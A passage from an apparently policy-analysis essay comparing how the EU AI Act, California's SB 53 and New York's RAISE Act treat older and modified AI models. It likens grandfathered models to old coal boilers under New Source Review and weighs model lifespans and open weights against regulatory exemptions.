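Two companies can make the same change to the same model, one in June and the other in September, and only one has to comply. The Commission reasons that a developer can't foresee what outsiders will do to its model, so its own risk assessment won't cover their changes. That makes sense once the developer has to assess the risk. But until the grace period ends in August 2027, the developer of an older model doesn't have to, so a large upgrade could reach the market without any assessment under the Act.

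The threshold for outside companies that modify a model might cause problems for longer. If one company modifies a model using 30 percent of the original computing power, and a second then uses another 30 percent, neither has crossed the threshold on a plain reading. American power companies can similarly stay under the emissions limit by splitting work into separate projects.

OpenAI doesn't seem to be classifying new models as modifications of old ones to take advantage of these rules. The company declares in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) that GPT-5.2 isn't a modification of an earlier model, and it declares the same of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All three reached the EU market after the cutoff, so none has a grace period.

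But outsiders can't always tell whether a release is a new model or a version of an existing one. In August 2026 AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the training-data summaries that the Act requires. It found one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). One summary may be enough if OpenAI built Sol on Luna; otherwise OpenAI owed a second. A regulator deciding whether a model is exempt would have the same difficulty and would need the company's records to resolve it.

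### California and New York

California's SB 53 has no cutoff date that exempts older models. A large developer's safety framework has to cover all its frontier models, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to older models too. Only the duty to publish a report about each model is limited to new models and "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. The developer decides what counts as substantial, but a large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides.

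The final version of New York's RAISE Act appears to make the same distinction. This approach gives a developer little reason to keep an old model in service, since doing so avoids only one report. The remaining risk is that a developer will describe a large upgrade as a small one, which would hide information from the public, though the developer would still have to follow its framework.

### Whether old models last as long as old boilers

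AI models that run on their developers' own servers have much shorter lives than coal boilers. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and retired it two years later. Running an old model uses expensive chips that could run a better one, so developers usually want to retire it regardless of the law.

At that rate, many hosted models released before August 2025 will have been withdrawn by August 2027, when their grace period ends. The grace period in effect exempts these models fully, but this does little harm because few people will still be using them.

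Customers can delay a model's retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it within days because users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its release, which is still much shorter than the life of a boiler.

Business software can stay in use much longer. Some banks still run programs from the 1970s and 1980s, and a hiring tool that works well enough could also last for decades. A tool that relies on someone else's hosted model will have to switch models every few years, and each switch could count as a significant change in design. A company that wants to keep its exemption would therefore do better to build the tool on a model with published weights, which nobody can take away. Of the products the AI Act covers, these high-risk systems are the most likely to repeat what happened with coal. But the harm would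 be unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals, not the catastrophes that a strict AI risk tolerance is meant to prevent.

Models with published weights can stay in use the longest. Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, and even if the Commission ordered a recall, copies would remain on other people's computers. Ending the exemption for such a model would improve its documentation and perhaps reduce new downloads, but it would not take the old model out of use, as closing an old boiler does.

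Premise 2 also depends on whether the old or the new model is more dangerous. Old boilers were more dangerous than new ones, but new AI models probably pose a greater risk of catastrophe than old ones. METR's reviewers attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities, and older models are generally even less capable. If a strict tolerance held back new models and people kept using old ones, they might face more errors and weaker safeguards, but the risk of catastrophe would probably be lower.

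This advantage would shrink if people made the old models more capable by training them further or connecting them to better tools. A strict tolerance that exempted existing models would therefore need a different trigger from the one in Article 111. It could require regular tests of what an exempt model can do and end the exemption once the model passed a set level of ability, whether or not its design had changed. New Source Review, with its test of emissions, already works roughly like this. The developer of a hosted model could run the tests and switch the model off if necessary, but a regulator would have to decide on published weights before their release, allowing for improvements others might make later.
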